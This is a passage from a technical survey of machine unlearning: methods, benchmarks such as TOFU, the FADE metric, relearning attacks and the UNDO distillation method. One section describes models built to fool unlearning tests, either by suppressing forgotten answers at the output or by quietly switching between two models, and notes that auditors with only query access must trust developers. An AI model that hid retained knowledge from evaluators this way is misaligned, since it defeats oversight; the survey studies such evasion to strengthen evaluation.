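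A retain loss can make this worse. If a retained fact also depends on the general weight, the retain loss holds that weight at 3. The other weight then has to fall to −3, and unlearning has no effect on the held-out prompt. Setting both weights to zero would remove the target fact in every phrasing but damage the retained fact.

Results for the 820 models differed by unlearning method. In a statistical test on held-out prompts, 77% to 87% of the models from KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO kept significant knowledge of the forget facts. Task-vector negation and the mask made models forget these facts across phrasings but harmed the retained facts. The mask method uses the same KL objective as KL reversion, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a mask can only remove weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can add a small correction for one phrasing.

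Larger models show the same narrowness across languages. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught Llama 3, Qwen3 and Tiny Aya models facts from TOFU and another benchmark in one language at a time, and trained a matching retain-only model for each. They measured removal with the average probability $p$ of the correct answers:

$$\text{removal}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{orig}}-p_{\mathrm{unl}}}{p_{\mathrm{orig}}-p_{\mathrm{ret}}}$$

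At 100% removal, the unlearned model gives the answers the same average probability as the retrained model does. Skow and colleagues stopped unlearning once removal reached 95% in the training language, then tested the model in up to 173 other combinations of language and script.

| Method | Removal, training language | Removal, other languages | Languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
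|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 100% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the text to be forgotten, matched the retrained model's average almost perfectly in the training language. In the worst language, however, three quarters of the access to the knowledge remained. Gradient ascent had more effect across languages but overshot the retrained model. Changing the alphabet could be enough to recover a fact. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin script, the probability the model gave to one author's genre fell from 0.54 to below 0.001. When the same question was written in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

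A model that fails direct questions about a fact may still reveal it when asked indirectly or in reverse. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning of the Challenger disaster on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. They counted a fact as retained if any of several versions of a question revealed it. After RMU, direct questions revealed 4% of the facts, direct and indirect questions together revealed 80%, and reverse questions revealed 100%. For NPO, the figures were 16%, 28% and 92%.

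Training on more varied prompts is part of the remedy. When Peleg and colleagues used a broader set with reverse questions and many paraphrases, NPO's figure for reverse questions fell from 92% to zero, and its figure for indirect questions, which were still absent from training, fell from 28% to 12%. RMU barely improved. How the model first learned a fact also matters. In 44 of the 48 comparisons in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), models that had learned each fact from several paraphrases unlearned it at least as well as models that had learned it from one description. Yu and colleagues found that the order of training stages affects whether probability moves from the unlearned response to paraphrases of it or to different content. A test that used only the original wording would count both as forgetting.

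None of these larger experiments matched a reference model's full output distribution, so they don't measure how narrow unlearning by that method would be. The advice drawn from them still applies, though. A developer with a reference model can run that model on paraphrases, reversed questions and translations, and add its outputs to the training targets.

### Testing the tests

A retrained model can also be used to check a test of unlearning, because it should pass any sound test. Yang and Yeung began with a fixed standard of three parts. The unlearned model had to show no significant knowledge on held-out prompts, and its negative log-likelihood on retained facts had to be at most 0.5. It also had to pass a *round trip*, in which they taught it the forget facts again and checked that it returned to within 0.5 nats of the original model on retained facts and Wikipedia text.

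Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models met the standard, but this is weak evidence against the methods, because the standard was nearly impossible to meet for reasons unrelated to forgetting. The retrained model met it in only 1 of the 45 cells. It stayed within the limit on retained facts in 11 cells and passed the round trip in 7. Even the original model, before any unlearning, stayed within that limit in just 4 cells, because models of this size had not memorised the invented facts well enough. Teaching the original model facts it already knew moved it more than 0.5 nats in 31 cells.

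A fairer standard measures the distance from the retrained model and allows for the variation between retrainings. Yang and Yeung estimated this variation by retraining three times in one cell per family. It ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the five families, with the median of 0.93 given in the first section. A two-nat difference on one fact could therefore be chance in the Qwen family, which varied most, but a real discrepancy in another family. With tolerances set for each family, 38 of the 820 models passed, in 15 cells. Of these 38 models, 29 were Qwen models and none came from KL reversion. Only 4 models passed when every family had to meet the strictest tolerance.

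Three retrainings give only a rough estimate of the noise, and the original model is another source of variation. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that an image classifier's unlearning results can depend heavily on the seed used to train the original model. Retraining results usually varied less. A comparison that uses several retrained models but only one original model can therefore look more certain than it is.

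The held-out part of the standard performed much better. It needs the base model but no retrained model. It ranks the forgotten and never-learned facts together by how far their scores have moved from the base model's, and rejects the unlearned model if the forgotten facts cluster near the low end more than chance would explain.

The test can reject a model only if there are enough never-learned facts. With four forgotten and four never-learned facts, there are only 70 ways to choose which four ranks the forgotten facts occupy, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. A cell had up to 20 unlearned models, and correcting for that many tests requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so no model could fail, however much knowledge it retained. With 16 never-learned facts, there are 4,845 arrangements and the smallest p-value is 0.0002. The test then rejected 498 of the 820 models,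 up from none. Adding these facts takes little extra work because the models only have to score them.

Yang and Yeung validated this test on a separate set of prompts that they had kept sealed and used once. It rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the retrained model in 44. But passing it shows only that the test found no significant knowledge. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, within a tolerance of 0.93 nats.

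A model can also be built to fool the test. Yang and Yeung took the original model, left its knowledge intact, and lowered the probability of the supposedly forgotten answers at the output. This model passed the held-out test in 28 of the 45 cells, because the test checks only for too little forgetting, not too much. Requiring the outputs to be close to the retrained model's caught most of these cases, but in 12 cells the suppressed model passed every output test. Another disguised model used the base model to answer questions about the forgotten subjects and the original model to answer everything else. The test detected it in 35 cells, because the two models had come to respond differently to unfamiliar facts, which exposed the switch between them. Catching the remaining cases would require access to the weights or a relearning test.

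These two models were built to deceive, and a developer who fine-tunes honestly is unlikely to produce either by chance. The figure of 12 in 45 therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary methods escape detection. But it means an outside auditor who can only ask questions has to trust the developer to some extent.

Output tests can also miss a deletion that really happened. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on two datasets to study the removal of single examples by retraining, so every deletion was real. A membership inference attack still missed many of them. For 7.8% of the examples, they could detect the deletion only by looking at internal activations beyond those that the model's final layer uses. If removing an example hardly changes the outputs, agreement with the retrained model is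 weak evidence of unlearning, because the original model would agree with it too.

Luo and colleagues also show how a partial deletion can be mistaken for a complete one. Suppose a linear score is meant to be high only when examples 1 and 2 are both deleted. If the measurements after the full deletion lie halfway between those from two partial deletions, the full deletion's score is the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both. An evaluator who compares the full deletion only with deletions of unrelated examples would not notice this problem.

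### When the retained data imply the forgotten fact

The held-out test assumes that a forgotten fact should look like one the model never learned. Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about when this kind of reasoning can work. The evaluator has no retrained model, but sees the unlearned models' scores on the forgotten facts, the original model's scores on facts it never learned, and the results of the round trip. Under the theorem's assumptions, the evaluator can reliably choose a good unlearned model if and only if these observations determine the retrained model's score on the forgotten facts.

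Suppose a model has to forget that an invented author, Mira Tolen, was born in Karvik. If the retain set contains nothing about Tolen's origins, the retrained model gives "Karvik" a negative log-likelihood of 8. Now suppose one document in the retain set mentions that Tolen was born in the same house as the painter Oden Vask, and another gives Karvik as Vask's birthplace. A retrained model that connects these two facts gives "Karvik" a negative log-likelihood of 1.

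Now suppose everything the evaluator can see is the same in both cases, including one unlearned model that scores 8 and another that scores 1. The evaluator has to make the same choice both times, so it will be wrong once. Testing never-learned facts doesn't help, because scores on those facts reflect complete ignorance, which is the wrong target in the second case.

Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the proof needs some strong assumptions. One is that no unlearned model counts as good in both cases, and another is that the round trip picks a good model from those that have forgotten enough. The result also doesn't cover evaluators who can inspect the weights or know the training pipeline.

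A developer may still be able to tell which case applies. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and measured how well it then predicted the forgotten fact. In an experiment that used chains of aliases to vary how easily facts could be inferred, this estimate ranked the cases in almost the same order as a retrained model did, with a correlation of 0.97. The average error was 1.7 nats, so the estimate is more useful for identifying an inferable fact than for deciding how much of it to forget. The method also requires the developer to find the evidence first.

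Some researchers also want to stop a model from inferring the deleted information from other facts it knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct the target, and counts a chain as broken once the model gets at least one of its facts wrong. A person who asks for deletion may want this, but it makes the model less like one retrained without the data, which would still know every fact in the chain.

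The never-learned level is misleading on TOFU. Yang and Yeung applied their test to Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters. The retrained model gave the forgotten answers a negative log-likelihood of roughly 0.5 to 2, compared with nearly 8 for new questions and answers. The test rejected all 16 unlearned models with each of three seeds, and no reasonable amount of forgetting would have let a model pass. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found a related effect in a multiple-choice version of TOFU, where fine-tuning on questions about some authors improved accuracy on questions about others.

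### TOFU's forget quality

*TOFU* supplies a retrained model, which removes the need for a never-learned level. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned one model on all 200 authors and others on the sets that remained after removing 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictional, the models cannot have learned about them in pretraining.

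The benchmark's main measure starts from a *truth ratio* for each question $q$:

$$R(q)=\frac{\frac15\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the five $\hat a$ are false answers in the same format, and the exponents adjust for the number of tokens. For a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase gives historical fiction and one false answer gives romance. If the original model's adjusted probabilities are 0.6 for the paraphrase and 0.3 on average for the false answers, the ratio is 0.5. A model that cannot distinguish the paraphrase from the false answers has a ratio of about 1.

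Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every forget question with both the unlearned and the retrained model. They compare the two sets of ratios using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the *forget quality*. Above 0.05, the test cannot distinguish the models at the usual level of significance. With a 10% forget set, the forget quality of a Llama 2 7B model trained on all the authors was about $10^{-19}$. None of four simple methods, including gradient ascent, reached 0.05 with the 1% forget set. Some scored well with larger forget sets, but the resulting models were no longer usable.

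A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes this point and reports that every method it tested scored worse when the forget set grew from 1% to 5% of the authors. Suppose the largest gap between the distributions is 0.2. With the 40 questions of the 1% set, the p-value is about 0.4, which counts as success. With the 400 questions of the 10% set, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. The larger number of questions may therefore explain part of the fall in ULD's forget quality on larger forget sets.

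The test also misses some differences. It pools the ratios from all the questions, so two models could have the same distribution of ratios but different ratios on every question. And because the measure is a ratio, a broken model can score the same as one that never learned the facts. The ratio is 1 whether the true and false answers both have an adjusted probability of 0.4 or both have a probability of one in a billion.

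Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found that the result depends heavily on the reference answers. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1% of the authors. Forget quality, reported as a logarithm where 0 is ideal, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But when asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the forgotten authors, the model repeated word for word the original answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrases in the formula with the original answers, the score dropped to −31.05.

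A score of −5.03 is far below the threshold, whose logarithm is −1.3, so this model still failed TOFU's test. The apparent progress is misleading, which matters because papers often rank methods that all fail.

### Comparing whole answers with FADE

Cho and colleagues propose to let the models supply the answers. Their measure is called *Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence*, or FADE. For a prompt $c$ it adds the KL divergences in both directions:

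$$\mathrm{FADE}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{ret}}(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ret}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{unl}}(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{unl}}(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{unl}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ret}}(x\mid c)}\right]$$

Each $x$ is a complete answer. The estimate of the first term compares the probabilities that the two models give to each of 100 answers sampled from the retrained model. This term is large if the unlearned model gives low probability to the guesses that a model without the knowledge would make. The estimate of the second term uses 100 answers from the unlearned model, and the term is large if these include refusals, gibberish or remembered facts to which the retrained model gives low probability. The score between two retrained models with different seeds gives a realistic lower limit.

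Cho and colleagues tested five methods on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, and none came close to that baseline. NPO levelled off far above it, as did DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals. Gradient ascent moved further away as training went on, with or without a retain loss. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of some guesses from model A about the profession of an author's father. A, B and C are models retrained with different seeds.

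| Guess | A | B | C | DPO | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
| A dermatologist | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 1,728 |
| An accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

The father was a civil engineer. The retrained models did not know this, but they had learned how TOFU answers are worded and what kinds of jobs parents have in the dataset. This helps explain why never-learned questions were such a poor guide to TOFU. A score averaged over the whole answer can be low because the wording is predictable, even if the model doesn't know the fact.

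The unlearned models had lost these natural guesses. The gradient ascent model repeated the word "narratives", and the NPO model produced rambling text about hairdressers and electricians. The DPO model sometimes declined to answer and sometimes gave the father's job as civil engineer. The fifth method, which uses an inverted hinge loss, had nearly ideal forget quality with the 10% forget set, but its model replied with a string of "the".

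The results for image generators were similar. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures in many artistic styles, then removed one painter's style at a time. The benchmark's usual score is the share of pictures that a classifier does not recognise as being in the forgotten style. FADE is harder to compute for image generators, so they approximated it from the models' errors when removing noise from pictures. The table gives the results for Monet.

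| Model | Pictures not recognised as Monet | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 |
| Retrained, different seed | 100% | 0.27 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 |
| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 |
| SHS | 77% | 171.6 |

All four unlearning methods produced models that were further from the retrained model than the original model was. When prompted for a Monet, the retrained models produced images in a recognisable style unrelated to his, consistently across seeds. Images from EDiff and ESD had hardly any style.

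None of the methods in these experiments tried to match a model that never saw the data, so their high FADE scores, if anything, support reference matching. A matching loss minimises something close to FADE on the forget set, so a model trained to match the reference should have low FADE scores on the prompts used in its loss.

FADE is also limited because it needs a retrained model and its 100 samples can miss a rare leak. If an unlearned model gives the forgotten answer once in a thousand attempts, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 samples contains it. The score also has no upper limit, so a collapsed model's enormous values are a poor measure of how much it remembers.

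Most importantly, FADE samples different answers to a fixed set of questions. Cho and colleagues computed it on TOFU's own forget questions, so a model that had forgotten only those phrasings could score well. The formula doesn't require using those questions. An evaluator with a retrained model could sample answers to held-out paraphrases, reversed questions and translations, and compare the result with the difference between two retrained models on the same prompts.

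## Does a model that matches the reference still hold the knowledge in its weights?

Tests on paraphrases and translations only measure what a model outputs now. Lee and colleagues used the relearning test to look for knowledge left in the weights of language models. They gave the unlearning method the best possible reference, a real retrained model, and then tried to teach the unlearned model the forgotten content again.

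### Matching a model that never learned Korean

Their original model learned English and Korean, and the retrained model learned only English. They repeated the experiment on arithmetic with models of 300 million parameters. The original arithmetic model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English text. The retrained one learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division.

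Lee and colleagues then trained each original model to minimise KL(retrained ‖ student) on its whole training mixture, including the forget data. This was far more matching than would be practical for most unlearning methods. In the arithmetic case it took 1,000 steps, as many as the original training. The divergence fell towards zero in both cases, so the matched model predicted Korean text about as badly as a model that had never learned the language.

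The relearning test lasted 500 steps. For the language models, this meant training on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the original training data. Lee and colleagues ran the test at ten learning rates and, at each point in the test, used the result from the rate that had produced the most recovery. The matched models regained Korean and multiplication much faster than the retrained models at every learning rate.

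The test measures how quickly a model learns, since any model can learn Korean from enough Korean text. Lee and colleagues mention in an online discussion of the paper that even the retrained arithmetic model reached about 50% on multiplication and division under the strongest attack.

### The same outputs in a new network

The matching might have caused the fast relearning. The student processed a great deal of Korean text while learning to imitate the retrained model, which could have prepared it to learn the language. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues trained another student from random weights to match the same outputs on the same text.

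| Model | Starting weights | Training | Relearning of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Random | English text | Slow |
| Random student | Random | Retrained model's outputs on English and Korean | About as slow |
| Matched original | Original model's | Retrained model's outputs on English and Korean | Much faster |

The random student's divergence from the retrained model also fell towards zero, and it relearned about as slowly as the retrained model. The two students had the same architecture and teacher, so the difference in relearning speed must come from their starting weights. A better reference could not have prevented this difference, because the retrained model was already ideal. The references in earlier sections are easier to produce, but they are all meant to approximate such a model. An original model that matched one of them would start from the same weights as the student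 that relearned faster.

The experiment used only small models, and the forgotten skills were broad. Korean made up half of the original language model's training data, whereas one person's records would leave a much fainter trace. The average divergence can also be near zero when the models differ slightly on particular inputs, so the matched model may have kept a slight advantage in Korean.

Yu and colleagues found related behaviour in larger models. In Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, they compared pairs of models that had gone through the same training stages in different orders. Some pairs gave nearly identical predictions on the forget and retain prompts but diverged once the same unlearning procedure began, so their outputs did not determine how they would respond to further training.

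### Why gradient descent leaves the old structure in place

Many different internal states can produce the same output. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves this for classifiers with a linear final layer. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer turns 512 internal activations into 10 logits. At least 502 of the 512 dimensions therefore have no effect on the logits, and a model's activations can shift along them without changing any prediction. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a shift.

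A model with two weights illustrates why it might. Let $a$ be how strongly an internal unit responds to a Korean phrase and $b$ how strongly the output depends on that unit, so that the logit for the correct next word is $ab$. The original model has $a=3$ and $b=1$, which gives a logit of 3, and the reference gives 0. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight:

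$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\tfrac12(ab)^2=ab\cdot b\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\tfrac12(ab)^2=ab\cdot a$$

The larger weight therefore changes more slowly. If the steps are small, $a^2-b^2$ keeps its initial value of 8, so training ends at $b=0$ and $a=\sqrt8\approx2.83$. The output now matches the reference exactly, but the unit still responds to the phrase with 94% of its old strength.

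During relearning, the logit at first rises at a rate proportional to $a^2+b^2$. This sum is 8 for the matched model and 0.01 for a model that never learned the phrase, with $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, so the matched model's logit initially rises 800 times as fast. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would eventually remove the leftover $a$, but at the settings Lee and colleagues used for their language model, it shrinks a weight by at most 0.004% per step.

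Lee gives a similar explanation in a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Networks learn weights that help with prediction, and the same weights support many abilities at once. Output training suppresses one ability but leaves its supporting structure intact, and the easiest way to relearn the ability is to reconnect the output to that structure. Lee concedes that no formal argument shows this must happen.

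Experiments on small image networks also suggest that training history leaves lasting differences inside a model. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different early training switched to the same task and reached similar accuracy, but their internal representations still differed after 50,000 more updates. Information about the labels was similarly accessible in these networks and differed only in how it was arranged, so an internal difference is not enough to show that a model has kept knowledge it was meant to forget.

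### Distilling into new or damaged weights

Since the random student relearned slowly, Lee and colleagues asked whether a new network would also help when no retrained model exists. In *Unlearn-and-Distill*, they first applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then trained a randomly initialised student on the unlearned model's outputs over the whole pretraining corpus. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the corpus, whereas retraining would require finding all the forget data.

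The experiments used three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, a uniform target, and RMU. In both the language and the arithmetic experiments, the new student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. The result depended on the teacher. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and had dropped to 62% on addition and subtraction. With the uniform target, the teacher got 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction, and its student resisted relearning better.

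A teacher can also pass on knowledge through its predictions for harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer wants a model to forget one of the locations. When the teacher processes a permitted sentence about the other data centre, it may give both cities a high probability, and the student learns both. Removing the forget documents from the distillation data would not prevent this. Lee and colleagues report one such failure, in which a small model unlearned how to tell stories involving trees but its student relearned the skill easily. A reference model that never saw the forget data does not have this knowledge to pass on.

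Training a new student took about as much compute as retraining, which surprised Lee and colleagues. They therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retain data, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

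The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\mathrm{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α = β = 1 it is a new network. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its random counterpart is 0.20. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. At these settings the method mostly shrinks the weights and adds only a little noise. Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α.

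They measured robustness by comparing performance $P$ on the forget data after relearning:

$$\frac{P_{\mathrm{UNDO}}-P_{\mathrm{teacher}}}{P_{\mathrm{retrained}}-P_{\mathrm{teacher}}}$$

A value of 0 means UNDO is no better than the ordinary unlearning method, and 1 means it resists relearning as well as retraining does. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with α, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining, with 60% to 80% of the compute.

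That saving is modest. A reader commenting on Lee and colleagues' online summary pointed out that even 50% robustness took about 30% of the compute for retraining, and had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1%. The researchers agreed that 30% is a lot of compute, but thought that better distillation techniques could lower it. UNDO's clearer advantage is that it needs few labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. They had the model unlearn the biology and cybersecurity topics in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. UNDO made both unlearning methods they tried more resistant to relearning, but lowered the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 4.88% on average. Once they accounted for this loss, UNDO balanced forgetting and general ability about as well as other methods.

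The damage in this experiment was mild, with α = 0.25. At α = 0.35, the MMLU score after distillation was only 0.37, compared with 0.55 for the original model. At α = 0.6, which had worked well in the small experiments, the score was 0.25, which is chance level. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number used to pretrain Gemma. The small models had needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining data to recover from the same damage. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that a large model would recover with more data.

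In the later essay, Lee goes further and suspects that no method will remove knowledge from ordinary networks both robustly and with little compute. UNDO is limited evidence for this because it damages every weight in the same proportion. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that how far a model's weights have moved doesn't by itself predict how well the model resists relearning. Smaller changes to the right weights might therefore work better than damaging all of them.

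### Relearning in other language models

Language models that have unlearned something by other methods often relearn it quickly. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compared several methods, models and types of data, and found that a little fine-tuning often restored the original behaviour. Forgetting that was hard to reverse usually came with general damage to the model, although one case seemed both irreversible and well targeted.

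The comparison with a retrained model is essential because a retrained model also learns from fine-tuning on forget data. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) includes this comparison for Llama 3.2 1B, with 5% of TOFU's invented authors as the forget set. Each model was fine-tuned on half of the forget set and then tested on its knowledge of the other half. Extraction strength is higher when a model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. The last column averages the differences from the retrained model in extraction strength and in overlap with the correct answers.

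| Model | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after | Difference from retrained after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.214 |
| Retrained | 0.060 | 0.070 | – |
| NPO | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.029 | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| RMU | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.104 |

RMU looked more thorough than NPO before the test, but much more of its lost knowledge came back. NPO ended up close to the retrained model, so starting from the original weights does not always lead to fast relearning after unlearning. This test was easier to pass than the one for Korean, because facts about one invented author reveal little about another, while each page of Korean helps a model predict the next.

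The result of a relearning attack also depends on its settings. When *Distance Is Not Enough* varied the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, three of the five settings were too weak to count as an attack. A failed relearning attack is therefore weak evidence of removal unless the same attack succeeds on another unlearned model.

### Comparing internal representations

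Evaluators can also look inside the models. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke trained small networks with two hidden layers on ten tabular datasets, such as medical and credit records, with ten random seeds each. They tested SCRUB, gradient ascent with and without a retain loss, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone, with a version of the random-teacher method as a further check. On average, all five methods passed the usual output tests. Accuracy held up, and a membership inference attack stayed within 5 percentage points of guessing.

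Cosma and Finke then compared the activations $h$ of the last hidden layer with those of a retrained model that had started from the same random seed. Their main measure uses the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same record:

$$M_2=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in F}\,\cos\big(h_{\mathrm{unl}}(x),h_{\mathrm{ret}}(x)\big)-\operatorname*{median}_{x\in R}\,\cos\big(h_{\mathrm{unl}}(x),h_{\mathrm{ret}}(x)\big)$$

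A negative value means the unlearned model differs more from the retrained one on forgotten records than on retained ones. The value was negative for every method and forget set size. For the four main methods, it was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations. The differences were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047, on a scale where identical activations have a similarity of 1.

Part of this may be an artefact of subtracting a median from a mean. If three retained records and three forgotten records had the same similarities of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.990, the mean would be 0.9957 and the median 0.998, so $M_2$ would be −0.0023 even though the groups are identical. When Cosma and Finke used the mean for both groups, only 3 of the 12 combinations remained significant, and 5 changed sign. Pairs of retrained models gave values centred near zero, which is somewhat reassuring, but the models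 in each pair had different seeds, unlike those in the main test. Training in small batches, as most developers do, also reversed the sign for three of the four methods. These results are too fragile to show that the networks kept knowledge of the forgotten records.

A larger effect appeared in a ResNet-18 trained to classify gender from photographs, where the forget set held every picture of certain people. For each forgotten picture, Cosma and Finke found the retained picture with the most similar representation inside the network, then ranked that similarity against the same measurement for retained pictures. The expected rank is 0.50. The original model's rank was 0.94 when the forget set held 1% of the pictures. After gradient ascent or fine-tuning, the rank was still between 0.70 and 0.91 across all sizes of forget set. This measure doesn't use a retrained model, and even retrained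 models deviated from 0.50 on some of the tabular datasets, so a high rank justifies further investigation but doesn't prove memory.

Yong and colleagues used larger differences and a better baseline. They made a ResNet-18 forget all the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and compared it with ten retrained models. To compare representations they used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between pictures in one network matches the pattern in another. It is 1 if the patterns are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to recover the original labels from the network's internal activations. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the model on five forgotten pictures until it recognised at least 90% of the aeroplanes in the test set.

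The table includes four of the seven methods, all of which reduced accuracy on aeroplanes to about zero. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, and POUR-D works on the internal representations. Amnesiac is an older method.

| Model | Membership attack | CKA with retrained models, aeroplanes | Probe accuracy, aeroplanes | Epochs to relearn | Accuracy on other classes after relearning |
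|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1% | 0.58 | 98% | – | – |
| Retrained | 26.3% | 0.80 | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 40.2% | 0.52 | 46% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) | 0% |
| SSD | 4.9% | 0.60 | 70% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 11.0% | 0.63 | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 4.2% | 0.09 | 75% | Never (0 of 3 runs) | – |

Retrained models had a CKA of 0.78 to 0.84 with one another, so all four methods differed from retraining by more than chance variation would explain. The best evidence of leftover knowledge comes from SSD and POUR-D. The probe detected aeroplanes more easily in their activations than in a retrained model's, and both relearned the class sooner while still recognising most other pictures.

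The measures agree poorly for the other two methods. Amnesiac had the least similar representation (the lowest CKA) and the highest probe accuracy of the four, but it did not relearn the class during the test. SCRUB's probe accuracy was almost the same as a retrained model's, and it reached 90% on the forgotten class within five epochs. But by then it got every picture from the other classes wrong, presumably because it labelled nearly everything an aeroplane. Neither a low CKA nor fast recovery alone proves that a model has kept the forgotten knowledge.

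None of the methods in these two papers trained the model to match a retrained model's outputs. The methods passed coarser tests, such as low accuracy on the forgotten class. The table's attack figures range from 4% to 40%, compared with 26% after retraining. Some of the internal differences may simply accompany differences in the outputs. The Korean experiment is stronger evidence about reference matching because the full output distributions nearly agreed before relearning began.

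### When matching the outputs is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter what remains in the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may only need to stop it from reciting a novel. Cosma and Finke acknowledge in *RULER* that they found no exploitable risk for a classifier whose users see only its predictions. Lee accepts in the essay that suppressing a behaviour may be enough, depending on the threat and how severe it is.

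Relying on output agreement works only while the weights stay unchanged. If the company publishes the model or lets customers fine-tune it, someone else can run the relearning test. The company's own updates can also restore forgotten knowledge by accident, just as fine-tuning on unrelated text brought back some of the answers that the JensUn model had forgotten. A developer who relies on output agreement would have to repeat the tests on held-out prompts after every update.

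The risk also depends on what an attacker already has. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, attacks that used the forgotten examples were strong, while those that used indirect substitutes recovered far less. If an attacker needs a person's phone number to make the model relearn it, they gain nothing from the attack. But a few examples of a skill can restore the ability to handle many others. Lee and colleagues needed less than 1% of the original Korean text to restore much of the model's ability to predict Korean text outside that sample.

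## Who can still tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the data?

A relearning test requires the model's weights, but most outsiders can only ask a model questions. How much an outsider can learn about a deletion depends on what they have access to. Some have a list of examples that the developer may have removed, and others have the weights or a copy of the original model.

### Testing candidate examples

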